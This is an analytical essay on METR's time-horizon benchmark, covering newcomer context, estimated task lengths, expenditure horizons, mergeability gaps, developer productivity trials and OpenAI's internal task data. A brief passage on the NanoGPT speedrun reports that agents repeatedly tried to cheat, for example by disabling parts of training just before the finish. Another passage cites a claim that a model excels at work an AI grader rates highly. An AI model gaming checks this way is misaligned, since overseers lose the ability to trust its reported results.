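The proposed benchmark would better test whether agents can take over an insider's work, because tasks that remove the need for context can't show how well agents handle it. But it would be much more expensive, and each group of insiders could be timed only on its own project. METR's Joel Becker, in a talk summarized by AI Engineer, also treats context as a limit on what can be learned about workplaces from time horizons. In his January note for METR, Kwa lists context among the ways the existing benchmark differs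 from real work, but says the slope of the long-run trend mattered more than any one model's horizon. That defense holds if insiders' advantage is about the same at every task length, but the SWE-bench Verified check gives some reason to doubt that it is.

### How long newcomers take to become productive

Research on onboarding suggests that learning a project's context takes far longer than an hour or two. In *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019), interviewees thought onboarding had taken them two to six months, and people with little or no work experience generally needed at least another month. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021) cites earlier findings that onboarding can take more than six months, even for developers who move from another team in the same company. Developers who change teams already know the employer's tools and habits, so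 much of what they lack must be specific to the new team and its code.

These figures depend on what people mean by being onboarded. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, uses a more concrete standard. It draws on records from eight large product groups at Microsoft to measure how long new hires took to reach the typical output of existing staff. New hires caught up first in how often they submitted code, then in how many lines they changed, and last in how many files they changed, which took roughly twice as long as submissions. The researchers attribute the longer time for files to the broader understanding needed to change several at once. They withheld the exact durations for confidentiality, but say that new hires often need weeks or months.

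More experienced new hires took about 20% longer than those straight out of college to submit their first code, and about 22% longer to catch up in the number of files they changed. Managers may have given them harder work, so this doesn't show that experience slows people down, but it does suggest that general skill is a poor substitute for knowing the project.

In a survey of 411 new hires, Rastogi and colleagues also found that many said poor documentation and waiting for access permissions had delayed their first contribution. Mentors and prior knowledge of the programming tools generally helped them get up to speed. METR's contractors get written instructions and a working environment, which removes some of these delays, but they have no mentor. A follow-up by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017) found that former interns and people located near the core development team did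 better at first and kept a smaller advantage later.

None of these studies timed newcomers and insiders on the same task, so they can't confirm METR's 5 to 18 times, but they can help check the reader's guess about month-long jobs. Suppose a newcomer's output rises steadily from zero to an insider's level over R months. After T months, where T is no more than R, the newcomer has done T²/(2R) months of insider work. A job that takes an insider one month would take the newcomer two months if R is two, and about three and a half months if R is six. These times are close to the reader's range. However, the model greatly overestimates the time newcomers need for short tasks. With R at two months, a five-minute issue would take a newcomer more than seven hours, whereas METR's baseliners needed about an hour and a half at most.

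### Albanie's case for faster progress

The machine learning researcher Samuel Albanie draws a more optimistic conclusion about AI from METR's experiment. He takes it that people work roughly 10 times faster on a project they know, and attributes most of that gain to time they have already spent learning. A new employee can learn from chat threads, emails, plans and old issues, but METR's agents got only what came with the task.

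Models can read far faster than people, so Albanie expects them to gain at least most of the same benefit once companies give them this material. He calls the unused information a "context overhang". An agent might eventually know a hundred relevant repositories and 100,000 chat threads, more than any employee could read. Since many long and valuable tasks require a lot of context, he predicts a sharp rise in time horizons, followed by smoother growth as the most useful material runs out. METR's trend, based on low-context tasks, would then be too conservative for longer work.

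The size of this jump depends on whose time sets the task length. An issue that takes a contractor 80 minutes and a maintainer five would count as an 80-minute task under METR's method. An agent that had read the project's history might solve it as easily as the maintainer and get credit for 80 minutes, rather than the five it would get if the maintainer's time set the length. Albanie accepts that his prediction doesn't apply if METR's chart is meant to forecast only low-context tasks.

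Albanie's argument also assumes that agents can use the context they receive. The agents in METR's experiment worked in the repository itself but still had trouble with its larger structure, so for those models more text may not have been enough. Companies would also have to let agents read confidential messages, a security problem that Albanie acknowledges but expects the economic benefits to overcome. And some of what insiders know was never written down.

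Time horizons did rise faster than the long-run trend soon afterward. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above the trend (p = 0.006). But o3 was working on self-contained tasks without extra context, so the result doesn't show that Albanie was right about the cause.

Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new hires begin to finish onboarding and produce economic value around then. They suggest that an agent able to complete month-long tasks might also acquire context as an employee does, by working on the project. But if onboarding often takes two to six months, a one-month time horizon may be too short for the projects where context matters most.

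## How is difficulty rated when contractors cannot be timed?

METR rates a task by the times of people who finish it, and few contractors finish tasks that take much more than a working day. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The best agents have since passed that length. METR and other researchers now use estimates for longer tasks, which often assume a different kind of person from the contractors.

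### Why timing breaks down

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour that METR has advertised, 3,200 hours would cost between $320,000 and $800,000. Failed attempts could easily account for the rest. About half the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the 2025 paper failed, and METR still had to pay for those hours.

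Most contractors stopped at around eight hours, whether or not they were close to finishing. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic imagines a task that takes people anywhere from one to 100 hours, with every time equally likely. It would get about the same rating as a task that takes one to ten hours, because only the people who finished early would count.

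The longer a task is, the fewer people can complete it. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay about the shortage of long tasks, argues that only very good programmers have a time horizon above eight hours. If so, the times METR collects on long tasks come from unusually skilled people and make the tasks look shorter than they would be for its usual contractors. ErnestScribbler thinks this bias could change the doubling time and has asked METR for the data to test it.

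The essay asks why METR, which has the money, hasn't added more tasks that take 16 hours to five days. A commenter points out that even the incomplete baselines in HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years, and adds that most work that takes people 16 hours or more isn't fully self-contained. The commenter expects long tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time, until the time horizon is no longer worth maintaining in its original form.

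LawrenceC, who works at METR, also replied that money isn't the only obstacle. METR and Epoch AI had built MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, but it was less representative than the existing suite, and models seem to have partly saturated it during development. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. Epoch believes this would take an engineer weeks, but that is a judgment rather than a recorded time.

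### How one estimate came about

The 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues already relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks, all in HCAST, and had human baselines for another 148. METR says that when it lacks reliable times, it uses either experts' estimates or the time someone took in a quality-assurance test.

No contractor successfully baselined abstractapplic's task, so METR's main evidence of its difficulty was the number of hours a playtester reported. METR required abstractapplic to recruit and manage the playtester, and paid them both more if the playtester reported more hours. abstractapplic reports being completely honest and trusts the playtester, but worries that the arrangement gave people a financial reason to exaggerate or lie.

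*Bounty*, METR's call for submissions, asked for some tasks that would take an engineer more than 20 hours. It also suggested judging difficulty by the cost of hiring a contractor to do the task, which should be $1,000 and ideally more than $5,000. METR had good reason to value long tasks, but paying more for higher reported hours gave contributors a financial interest in the figure it was trying to measure.

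METR's data lists the easy version of this task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. If each rating comes from a single attempt, honest error could explain the reversed order, since one person's time can easily be off by a factor of three.

When abstractapplic repeated METR's analysis using only the baselined tasks, the forecast for month-long tasks hardly changed. METR may have corrected the estimates well, or most of the estimated tasks may have been so hard that agents always failed them, in which case their exact lengths would make little difference. With β = 1, an agent with a one-hour time horizon has a 6% chance of completing a 16-hour task and a 3% chance of completing a 32-hour one, so it nearly always fails either way. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the chances are 43% and 27%, so an error in the task's length affects its measured horizon considerably.

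abstractapplic warned that errors in the estimates might not stay harmless as agents improved. Baselined tasks tend to be easier, with times that are probably too short, while estimated tasks tend to be harder, with lengths that may be too long. Combining them would stretch the upper end of the scale and make progress look too fast.

Thomas Kwa replied that he wished METR had baselines for all its tasks, but he expected METR to adopt a different framework for arguing that models are safe before it had those baselines. Neither his reply nor the other reply from METR addresses the payments to playtesters.

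### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the expanded suite of 228 tasks. All 73 additions came from HCAST, and METR also revised the human times for 26 existing tasks. METR reports these differences:

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with a human baseline | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
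| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The number of long tasks more than doubled, but the share with measured human times fell from 43% to 16%. The other 26 long tasks have estimated lengths.

The additional tasks narrowed METR's confidence intervals. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the intervals don't account for uncertainty in the task lengths, so they don't get wider when METR uses an estimate instead of a measured time.

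ErnestScribbler's reanalysis adds the missing uncertainty, including for tasks that nobody completed, which widens the intervals for individual models by 14%. An error shared by all the human times would have a much larger effect, moving every time horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3 if it were as large as the typical difference between one person and another. Doubling times change by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

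Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the recent trend. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made progress since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall, but a doubling time measured over two or three years depends noticeably on which tasks are included.

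Even the larger suite soon became too easy. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and 94% of the time on those of between 16 minutes and about an hour. More than a third of the suite was therefore almost no help in finding where the model started to fail. Lee gives the confidence interval for the model's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours, and LawrenceC agreed that the true horizon was beyond what METR could accurately measure with these tasks. METR posted its notice about measurements above 16 hours on May 8, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart.

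### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks with checkable answers to measure stronger models. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and horizons are doubling about every 110 days. The update also includes tasks that call for judgment and has an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates.

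To measure a 27-hour horizon well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than 27 hours. Most baselines in 2025 had an eight-hour limit, so they could not have produced times near 27 hours. METR would have to pay people for several days of work on each task or estimate the lengths. It already relied heavily on estimates in Time Horizon 1.1, where only five of 31 tasks were timed.

If the new task lengths had a shared error as large as the one in ErnestScribbler's test, the true horizon could be from about 12 to 62 hours. That range is very wide for deciding what work to give an agent. It matters less for forecasts, because at the current doubling time an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts them by a little over four months, provided that the error doesn't grow with task length.

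### Whose time does an estimate represent?

Researchers have several substitutes for a baseline, and each represents a different person's time.

| Source of the task length | Whose time it represents |
|---|---|
| An expert's forecast | The worker the expert imagines |
| A quality-assurance run | One tester, who may have had help |
| Solve times from a competition | Motivated specialists, often in teams |
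| A language model's estimate | The worker described in the prompt |
| AI models' success rates on the task | The people timed on the tasks that set the scale |

Forecasts are quick and can cover work of any length, but forecasters need to know whose time they are estimating. For SWE-bench Verified, they estimated the time for an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code, while METR's bounty specified an engineer with no context on the codebase. Without such an instruction, experts may think of themselves or a colleague and forecast the time of someone who already knows the code.

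The definition of task length can also vary between studies. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) combines benchmarks on which people attempted every task with others that have only approximate annotations. Where human success rates are known, it also treats a low rate as a sign of greater difficulty, which the original paper didn't do. A two-hour task in that study may therefore be easier than one that METR rated at two hours from successful attempts alone.

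A quality-assurance run records how long someone actually took to do the task. The tester is new to the task, so this time should be closer to a low-context contractor's time than an insider's forecast would be. But a single attempt is a noisy measurement, and any hints the tester gets could make the recorded time much too short.

Competitions can supply many solve times at no cost to the evaluator. Participants are usually new to the problem, but many have practiced on similar ones. The fastest time is an especially misleading measure of difficulty. If 100 equally qualified people attempted a problem and their times varied as much as METR estimates its contractors' times do, the winner would typically take only about an eighth of the usual time. A team's time also understates the total work if several members worked at once.

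Language models can estimate the length of thousands of tasks cheaply. *WeirdML time horizons* uses this method for a benchmark of machine learning problems, with language models estimating how long a median AI researcher would need without AI assistance. A single trend fits the resulting horizons well for models from June 2023 to February 2026. The post cautions that its human baselines aren't directly comparable with METR's, partly because METR timed experienced contractors and let them use AI on RE-Bench.

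A prompt can specify the worker more precisely than METR can when it hires contractors, but the model may still misjudge how long that worker would take. A good fit doesn't rule this out, because a constant error would leave the trend just as smooth. Researchers can check for such errors by having the model estimate times for tasks that people have already completed, and METR is among those interested in calibrating AI judges of difficulty this way. But most existing baselines are for tasks of eight hours or less, so researchers would have to assume that the same correction applies to tasks of several days.

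*BRIDGE* (2026) infers human times from how well AI models do on each task, using some tasks with known human times to set the scale. This method could estimate task lengths for existing benchmarks that nobody has timed. It works only if difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time, and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within this range, we can't reliably use models' results to distinguish a short task from one that takes people ten times as long. If every model fails a task, we also can't tell from the results whether it would take a person a day or a month.

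Rating tasks by AI performance and then using the ratings to measure AI is also somewhat circular. A task that is unusually easy for models would get a short length even if it takes people a long time, so the resulting horizons would not reflect some differences between people and models. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

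### Comparing people and agents by cost

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. It requires only a problem on which both can make gradual improvements, not a task length.

Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement for $1,000 and then makes no further progress. If people need $2,500 for each 1%, the agent is better value at any budget from $1,000 up to $2,500. Above that, people achieve more. The agent's expenditure horizon is therefore $2,500, even though it made all its progress with the first $1,000.

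METR used interviews with contributors and estimates from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to measure the effort behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. Both methods gave about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% speedup. Their agreement lends some support to model-estimated times, although the interviews relied on memory.

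The six AI models started from the record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The agents' expenditure horizons, from $0 to $3,300, are far below the roughly $250,000 of human effort over the whole contest. All six models are now well behind the best ones, so these figures are weak evidence of what current agents could do.

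The human cost figures are hard to reconcile. At a constant $2,500 for each 1% improvement, the contest's total 33-fold speedup would have cost almost $900,000, not $250,000. Early improvements may have been much cheaper than later ones. If so, an agent's expenditure horizon depends on which stage of the contest is used to estimate the human cost, and the fairest choice would be the stage at which the agents started.

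The people in this comparison also differ greatly from METR's contractors. They are a community of experts with high context, and the leading contributors have already learned which ideas don't work. Newcomers would probably need more hours for each 1%. If they needed twice as many at the same hourly rate, any expenditure horizon above zero would at least double.

At $150 an hour, the highest horizon of $3,300 would buy 22 hours of human work. This figure isn't comparable to the 27-hour time horizon in the November update, though the two look close, because it covers the work of experienced contributors and includes time spent on their failed ideas.

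Checking the agents' work also took some care, because some apparent gains were random noise and the models repeatedly tried to cheat, for example by turning off parts of the training just before the finish. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. He praised one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5, but described most of the others as little more than parameter adjustments.

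## Do agents that solve self-contained tasks do as well inside real projects?

Agents do worse inside real projects than on self-contained tasks of the same rated length, but the size of the gap varies by study. A few realistic complications within METR's benchmark lower success rates moderately, while in a 2025 test on real repositories, almost none of an agent's work was ready to merge. The studies also include different features of real work, so they suggest different reasons for the gap.

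### Messier tasks in METR's own benchmark

Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness by counting how many of 16 features common in real work each task had. These features include limited resources, novel situations and an environment that changes during the work. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

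They then compared agents' success on each task with the rate predicted from its length alone. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points on average. For an agent with a 50% chance of success and β = 1, this is like making the task about 40% longer.

In transcripts of failed runs, agents struggled when they had to search for information. In the invented customer export example, moving the rule about closed accounts into a separate document would create this problem, even if the agent could open that document.

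Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that agents weren't only getting better at tidy puzzles. However, even the messier group, with an average messiness score of 3.2, was fairly clean compared with ordinary work.

The figure of 8.1 points also depends on the list of features. Kwa and colleagues chose features they expected both to set real work apart and to affect agents' performance, so some negative relationship was likely. The score also weights all the features equally, although a changing environment might matter far more than a limited budget.

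We also can't extend the figure to much messier work. If the relationship stayed linear, a task with a messiness score of 10 would have a success rate 55 percentage points below that of an average task of the same length, so an agent with a 50% success rate on the average task would fall below zero. A program scored every task and none involved other agents, so we can learn little from the analysis about human grading or teamwork.

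### Passing the tests and getting merged

METR tested the effect of grading by giving 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to METR's *Research Update*, the agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge. With so few tasks, the true pass rate on the automatic tests could easily be 20% or 55%. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the agent's code as often passing all the tests but very rarely passing manual review.

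The usual faults were missing tests, thin documentation, bad formatting and code that would be hard to maintain. Automatic tests can miss all of these because they check what the code does. Maintainers notice them because someone will have to read and change the code later.

Code that fails review can still be useful. Reviewers estimated that solutions that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task. A human contributor would normally get comments from a reviewer and try again, but the agent had only one submission.

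The agent's pass rate was close to what its time horizon would predict. The tasks took people about 80 minutes, and an agent with a 59-minute horizon and β = 1 should succeed on 42% of tasks that long. The agent did slightly better than this comparison suggests, because these people knew the projects and METR's contractors would have taken longer. In this small sample, most of the drop in the agent's apparent ability came from human review of its code rather than from the unfamiliar repository.

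METR returned to the question in March 2026 with a note on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. The note's main finding, stated in its title, is that many solutions that pass the benchmark's tests would not be merged. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the note as part of its work on how benchmark success carries over to real use.

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched the benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published when it launched the model in November. The tasks differ from METR's, so we can't measure progress by comparing this score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure to produce anything mergeable. But the score makes it unlikely that today's agents still fail review nearly every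 time.

OpenAI also used FrontierCode 2.0 to promote its GPT-6.2 models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best scores were similar on most of the launch benchmarks, but OpenAI's models cost much less to run for those scores. He also writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems, but complains that it often misjudges what the user wanted and is good at producing work an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, even a benchmark designed to reward mergeable code could overstate how satisfied a maintainer would be.

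### Developers in their own repositories

An agent that rarely finishes a task alone can still help developers. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

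In a trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Dubach's essay on AI coding tools and productivity gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and even after the trial they believed that it had.

A useful agent can slow down someone who already knows the project. A developer who could fix a bug alone in an hour might spend ten minutes explaining it to an agent and waiting for a solution, then another ten reviewing the solution. If the agent succeeds a third of the time and the developer otherwise starts from scratch, the fix still takes an hour on average. If the review takes 15 minutes, the average rises to 65 minutes. A newcomer who would need three hours to fix the same bug alone would save an average of 35 minutes even with the longer review.

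The trial didn't measure agents' success rates, and its result applies to the tools and developers of early 2025. METR ran a larger follow-up with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the original trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Newly recruited | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

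Neither result rules out a slowdown, but METR thinks AI probably sped developers up, and by more than these figures suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Others kept particular tasks out of the trial for the same reason. According to Dubach, 30% to 50% of the developers reported doing this.

A trial can miss a large benefit from AI if developers withhold the tasks that AI would speed up. For example, if AI would halve the time on four of a developer's ten two-hour tasks, it would save four of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer withheld those four tasks, the trial would measure no saving.

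Developers also used several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to define. Someone who supervises three agents for an hour and completes three tasks could count each task as taking an hour or 20 minutes. METR also paid participants less than in the first trial, which may have changed who took part. It now considers this type of trial unreliable and is looking at other methods, including automated analysis of agents' transcripts.

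*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)* reanalyzes the follow-up data to see how much the benefit varies between tasks and developers. Its estimates range from a 5% to a 25% speedup, compared with 6% for METR's results overall. Adjusting for both tasks and developers gives 20%. The author chose assumptions that favor high figures, to explore how large the selection effects might be, and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

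Surveys can't easily replace the trial, since the developers in 2025 thought AI had helped when it had slowed them down. Some developers now report very large speedups, but METR warns that such reports can be unreliable.

Over roughly the same period, time horizons grew about fivefold, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If the estimates for the original developers are right, the ratio of their working time with AI to their time without it fell by only about 30%. The comparison is crude, but there is no reason to expect the two figures to move together, because an agent can become capable of much longer tasks while the developer still has to explain and check the work.

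### OpenAI's internal tasks

The most recent evidence from real work is OpenAI's estimate of how often its coding agents succeed at research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Both the hours and the success rates are estimates. Researchers' requests rarely come with a scoring program like those in METR's benchmark, so someone or something has to judge whether the agent did what the researcher wanted.

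Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for three broad categories between August and October. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) includes two narrower kinds of task that are not in OpenAI's own summary.

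| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

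Task length may explain some of these differences, since checking a training run probably takes less time than writing code for a serving system. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because launching a training run may also require knowledge of the company's own machines and procedures, and a mistake can waste expensive computing time.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If researchers stopped delegating work that agents did badly, success rates would rise without any improvement in the models. If they delegated harder work of the same length, the figures would understate the improvement.

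Success rates also depend on whether agents are allowed human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier data, from January to July, more than half of the successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. METR would not count such a run as a success, because it requires agents to finish without help. The November rates are for work that agents completed autonomously, so they are closer to METR's standard.

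### Does this contradict METR's time horizons?

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that data like these show benchmark time horizons are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

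Naam compares these figures with the 80% time horizons he would expect from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The expected horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times its figure, and roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times its figure. Naam says the gap is growing. He also finds that *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, overestimated the length of real tasks that agents can do by a factor of more than 100.

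The two scales may be based on different people's times. METR's hours measure how long a skilled newcomer takes, whereas an estimate for a task inside OpenAI may reflect how long one of its own researchers would take. Naam acknowledges that knowing the field could make a person up to ten times faster, but argues that the gap is much larger than tenfold.

METR's experiment with its own repository is a useful check because the issues that both groups attempted took maintainers five to 20 minutes, about the same as Naam's figures. The contractors took roughly 80 minutes longer than the maintainers. Adding 80 minutes would turn OpenAI's 16 minutes into 96 and Google's nine into 89, reducing the gaps to factors of about 5.5 and four. Dividing the original gaps by Naam's factor of ten instead leaves factors of about three and four. If the OpenAI and Google estimates are for an insider, context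 could explain a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. We can fit METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two ranges, using the geometric mean of each range as its length (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours):

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
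| β | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |

This is only an illustration, because two points determine each curve and the 80% horizon is far below the task lengths those points cover. The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted the data. Still, the curves show how agents can improve substantially on long tasks while their 80% horizon barely changes. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest measurements, but the curve became flatter, so the 80% horizon grew much less.

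A curve may be flat because some requests are impossible, however short. If 10% of requests are too vague or depend on broken tools, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With β = 1, these impossible requests halve its 80% horizon but shorten its 50% horizon by only a fifth. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its benchmark, while a company's records include whatever its staff asked for. Naam adjusts for impossible requests, but the 80% horizon is very sensitive to the size of the adjustment.

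At 50% success, the gap is smaller but still large. METR's highest horizon for a public model is 27 hours, about 12 times the illustrative figure of two hours and 13 minutes for OpenAI. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's staff may not have used that model. A fixed delay of 80 minutes for newcomers would explain little of this gap, since it would add only 60% to the OpenAI figure. Context could explain more if the delay grows with the size of the task. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it on tasks this long.

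Naam is therefore right that a company shouldn't expect an agent with a nine-hour benchmark horizon to complete nine-hour requests from its staff as often as it completes nine-hour benchmark tasks. METR's measurements can still be accurate for the tasks and people they cover. His argument weakens forecasts more than it weakens those measurements when the forecasts treat the benchmark trend as a direct measure of progress on real research. The OpenAI data suggest that this progress has been slower, especially where users need high reliability.

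### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's November 2026 update also tested work that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America, summarizing an MIT Technology Review report, describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

By contrast, recent models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

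Companies train models extensively on automatically scored tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Rewarding a model for its choice of research direction is harder, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

For *TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic researchers and fellows, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. The reviewers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which the reviewers had strong preferences, and tests whether a model prefers the same proposal in each pair.

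Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. With only 92 pairs, the model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The benchmark includes only pairs on which researchers had a strong preference, so the model had trouble with some of the clearer cases.

The model only had to compare two proposals, without finding its way around a repository or dealing with changing surroundings. A self-contained task can therefore still be hard for an agent because success depends on people's judgment. Experienced researchers may also draw on their knowledge of which approaches have failed, and much of that knowledge is unwritten.

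### Context, grading or messier work?

The gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and in real projects has at least three possible causes. Agents may lack context, people may grade the agents' work more strictly than a program does, or the work may be messier. Most of the evidence doesn't separate these causes.

| Evidence | What the researchers varied or compared | What they couldn't separate |
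|---|---|---|
| Messiness analysis | Tasks with more or fewer messy features | Messiness and missing information |
| Tests and manual review | Two ways of grading the same code | Strict grading and unfamiliar conventions |
| METR's own issues | Newcomers' and insiders' times | Context and skill |
| Developer trial | Work with and without AI | All three causes |
| OpenAI's internal data | Different months, task lengths and kinds of work | All three causes |
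| TASTE | Models' and researchers' preferences | Poor judgment and missing background knowledge |

Comparing test results with manual review of the same code gives the clearest evidence about grading. Neither the agent's knowledge nor the difficulty of the work can explain why identical code passed the tests but failed the review. The result supports stricter grading as one reason agents do worse inside real projects, at least for agents from early 2025.

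A reviewer may reject code for breaking a convention that the agent had no way of knowing. If a project's maintainers always put error messages in one file but never wrote this down, a contractor would probably put them in the wrong place too. The rejection would look like strict grading when the cause was missing context. But if the rule is in the contributors' guide and the agent didn't read it, the agent is at fault.

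The messiness analysis has a similar problem, because a task that requires the agent to search for information is messier but also gives the agent less context at the start. The analysis is still the best evidence that messiness has an effect separate from grading, since a program scored every task.

Most evidence about the effect of context comes from people. METR's contractors took much longer than its maintainers on the same issues, and agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. But METR didn't test whether the agents would have done better with the maintainers' knowledge.

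To test whether missing context holds agents back, researchers could give one agent the same set of real issues twice, once with only the repository and once with the project's old discussions and design notes as well. They could then run automatic tests on all the solutions and have maintainers review them without knowing which version the agent had received. If the extra material made more solutions mergeable but didn't help more of them pass the tests, some of the rejections that now seem due to strict grading would be due to missing context.

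## Does matching a contractor mean that an agent can replace a professional?

An agent with an eight-hour time horizon completes about half of the benchmark tasks that take a skilled newcomer eight hours. This doesn't mean it can do a professional's day of work, but people often read it that way. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many took METR's 2025 study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. Witkin finds the same idea behind many social media posts that share METR's chart.

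### From a time horizon to a job

Written out in full, the inference has five hidden premises between the measurement and the conclusion:

1. The agent completes half of the benchmark tasks that take a contractor eight hours.
2. The benchmark tasks represent the professional's job.
3. Context doesn't matter, so a task that takes a contractor eight hours also takes the professional eight hours.
4. Completing half of the tasks is enough.
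5. It costs little to find out which half.
6. The job is a set of separate tasks that someone can hand over one at a time.
7. Therefore, the agent can do the professional's day of work.

METR measures only the first of these. The premises may be true of one job and false of another.

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. The horizon is closer to what a low-context person can do in eight hours than to what an experienced professional does in a day. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and meeting standards that a program can't score. These reasons cast doubt on the premises about representative tasks, context and separability. They don't cover reliability or the cost of checking the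 agent's work, which matter just as much to an employer.

### Do the tasks represent the job?

In 2025, METR compared time horizons on nine benchmarks. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, science questions and math contests, but their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR notes that these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

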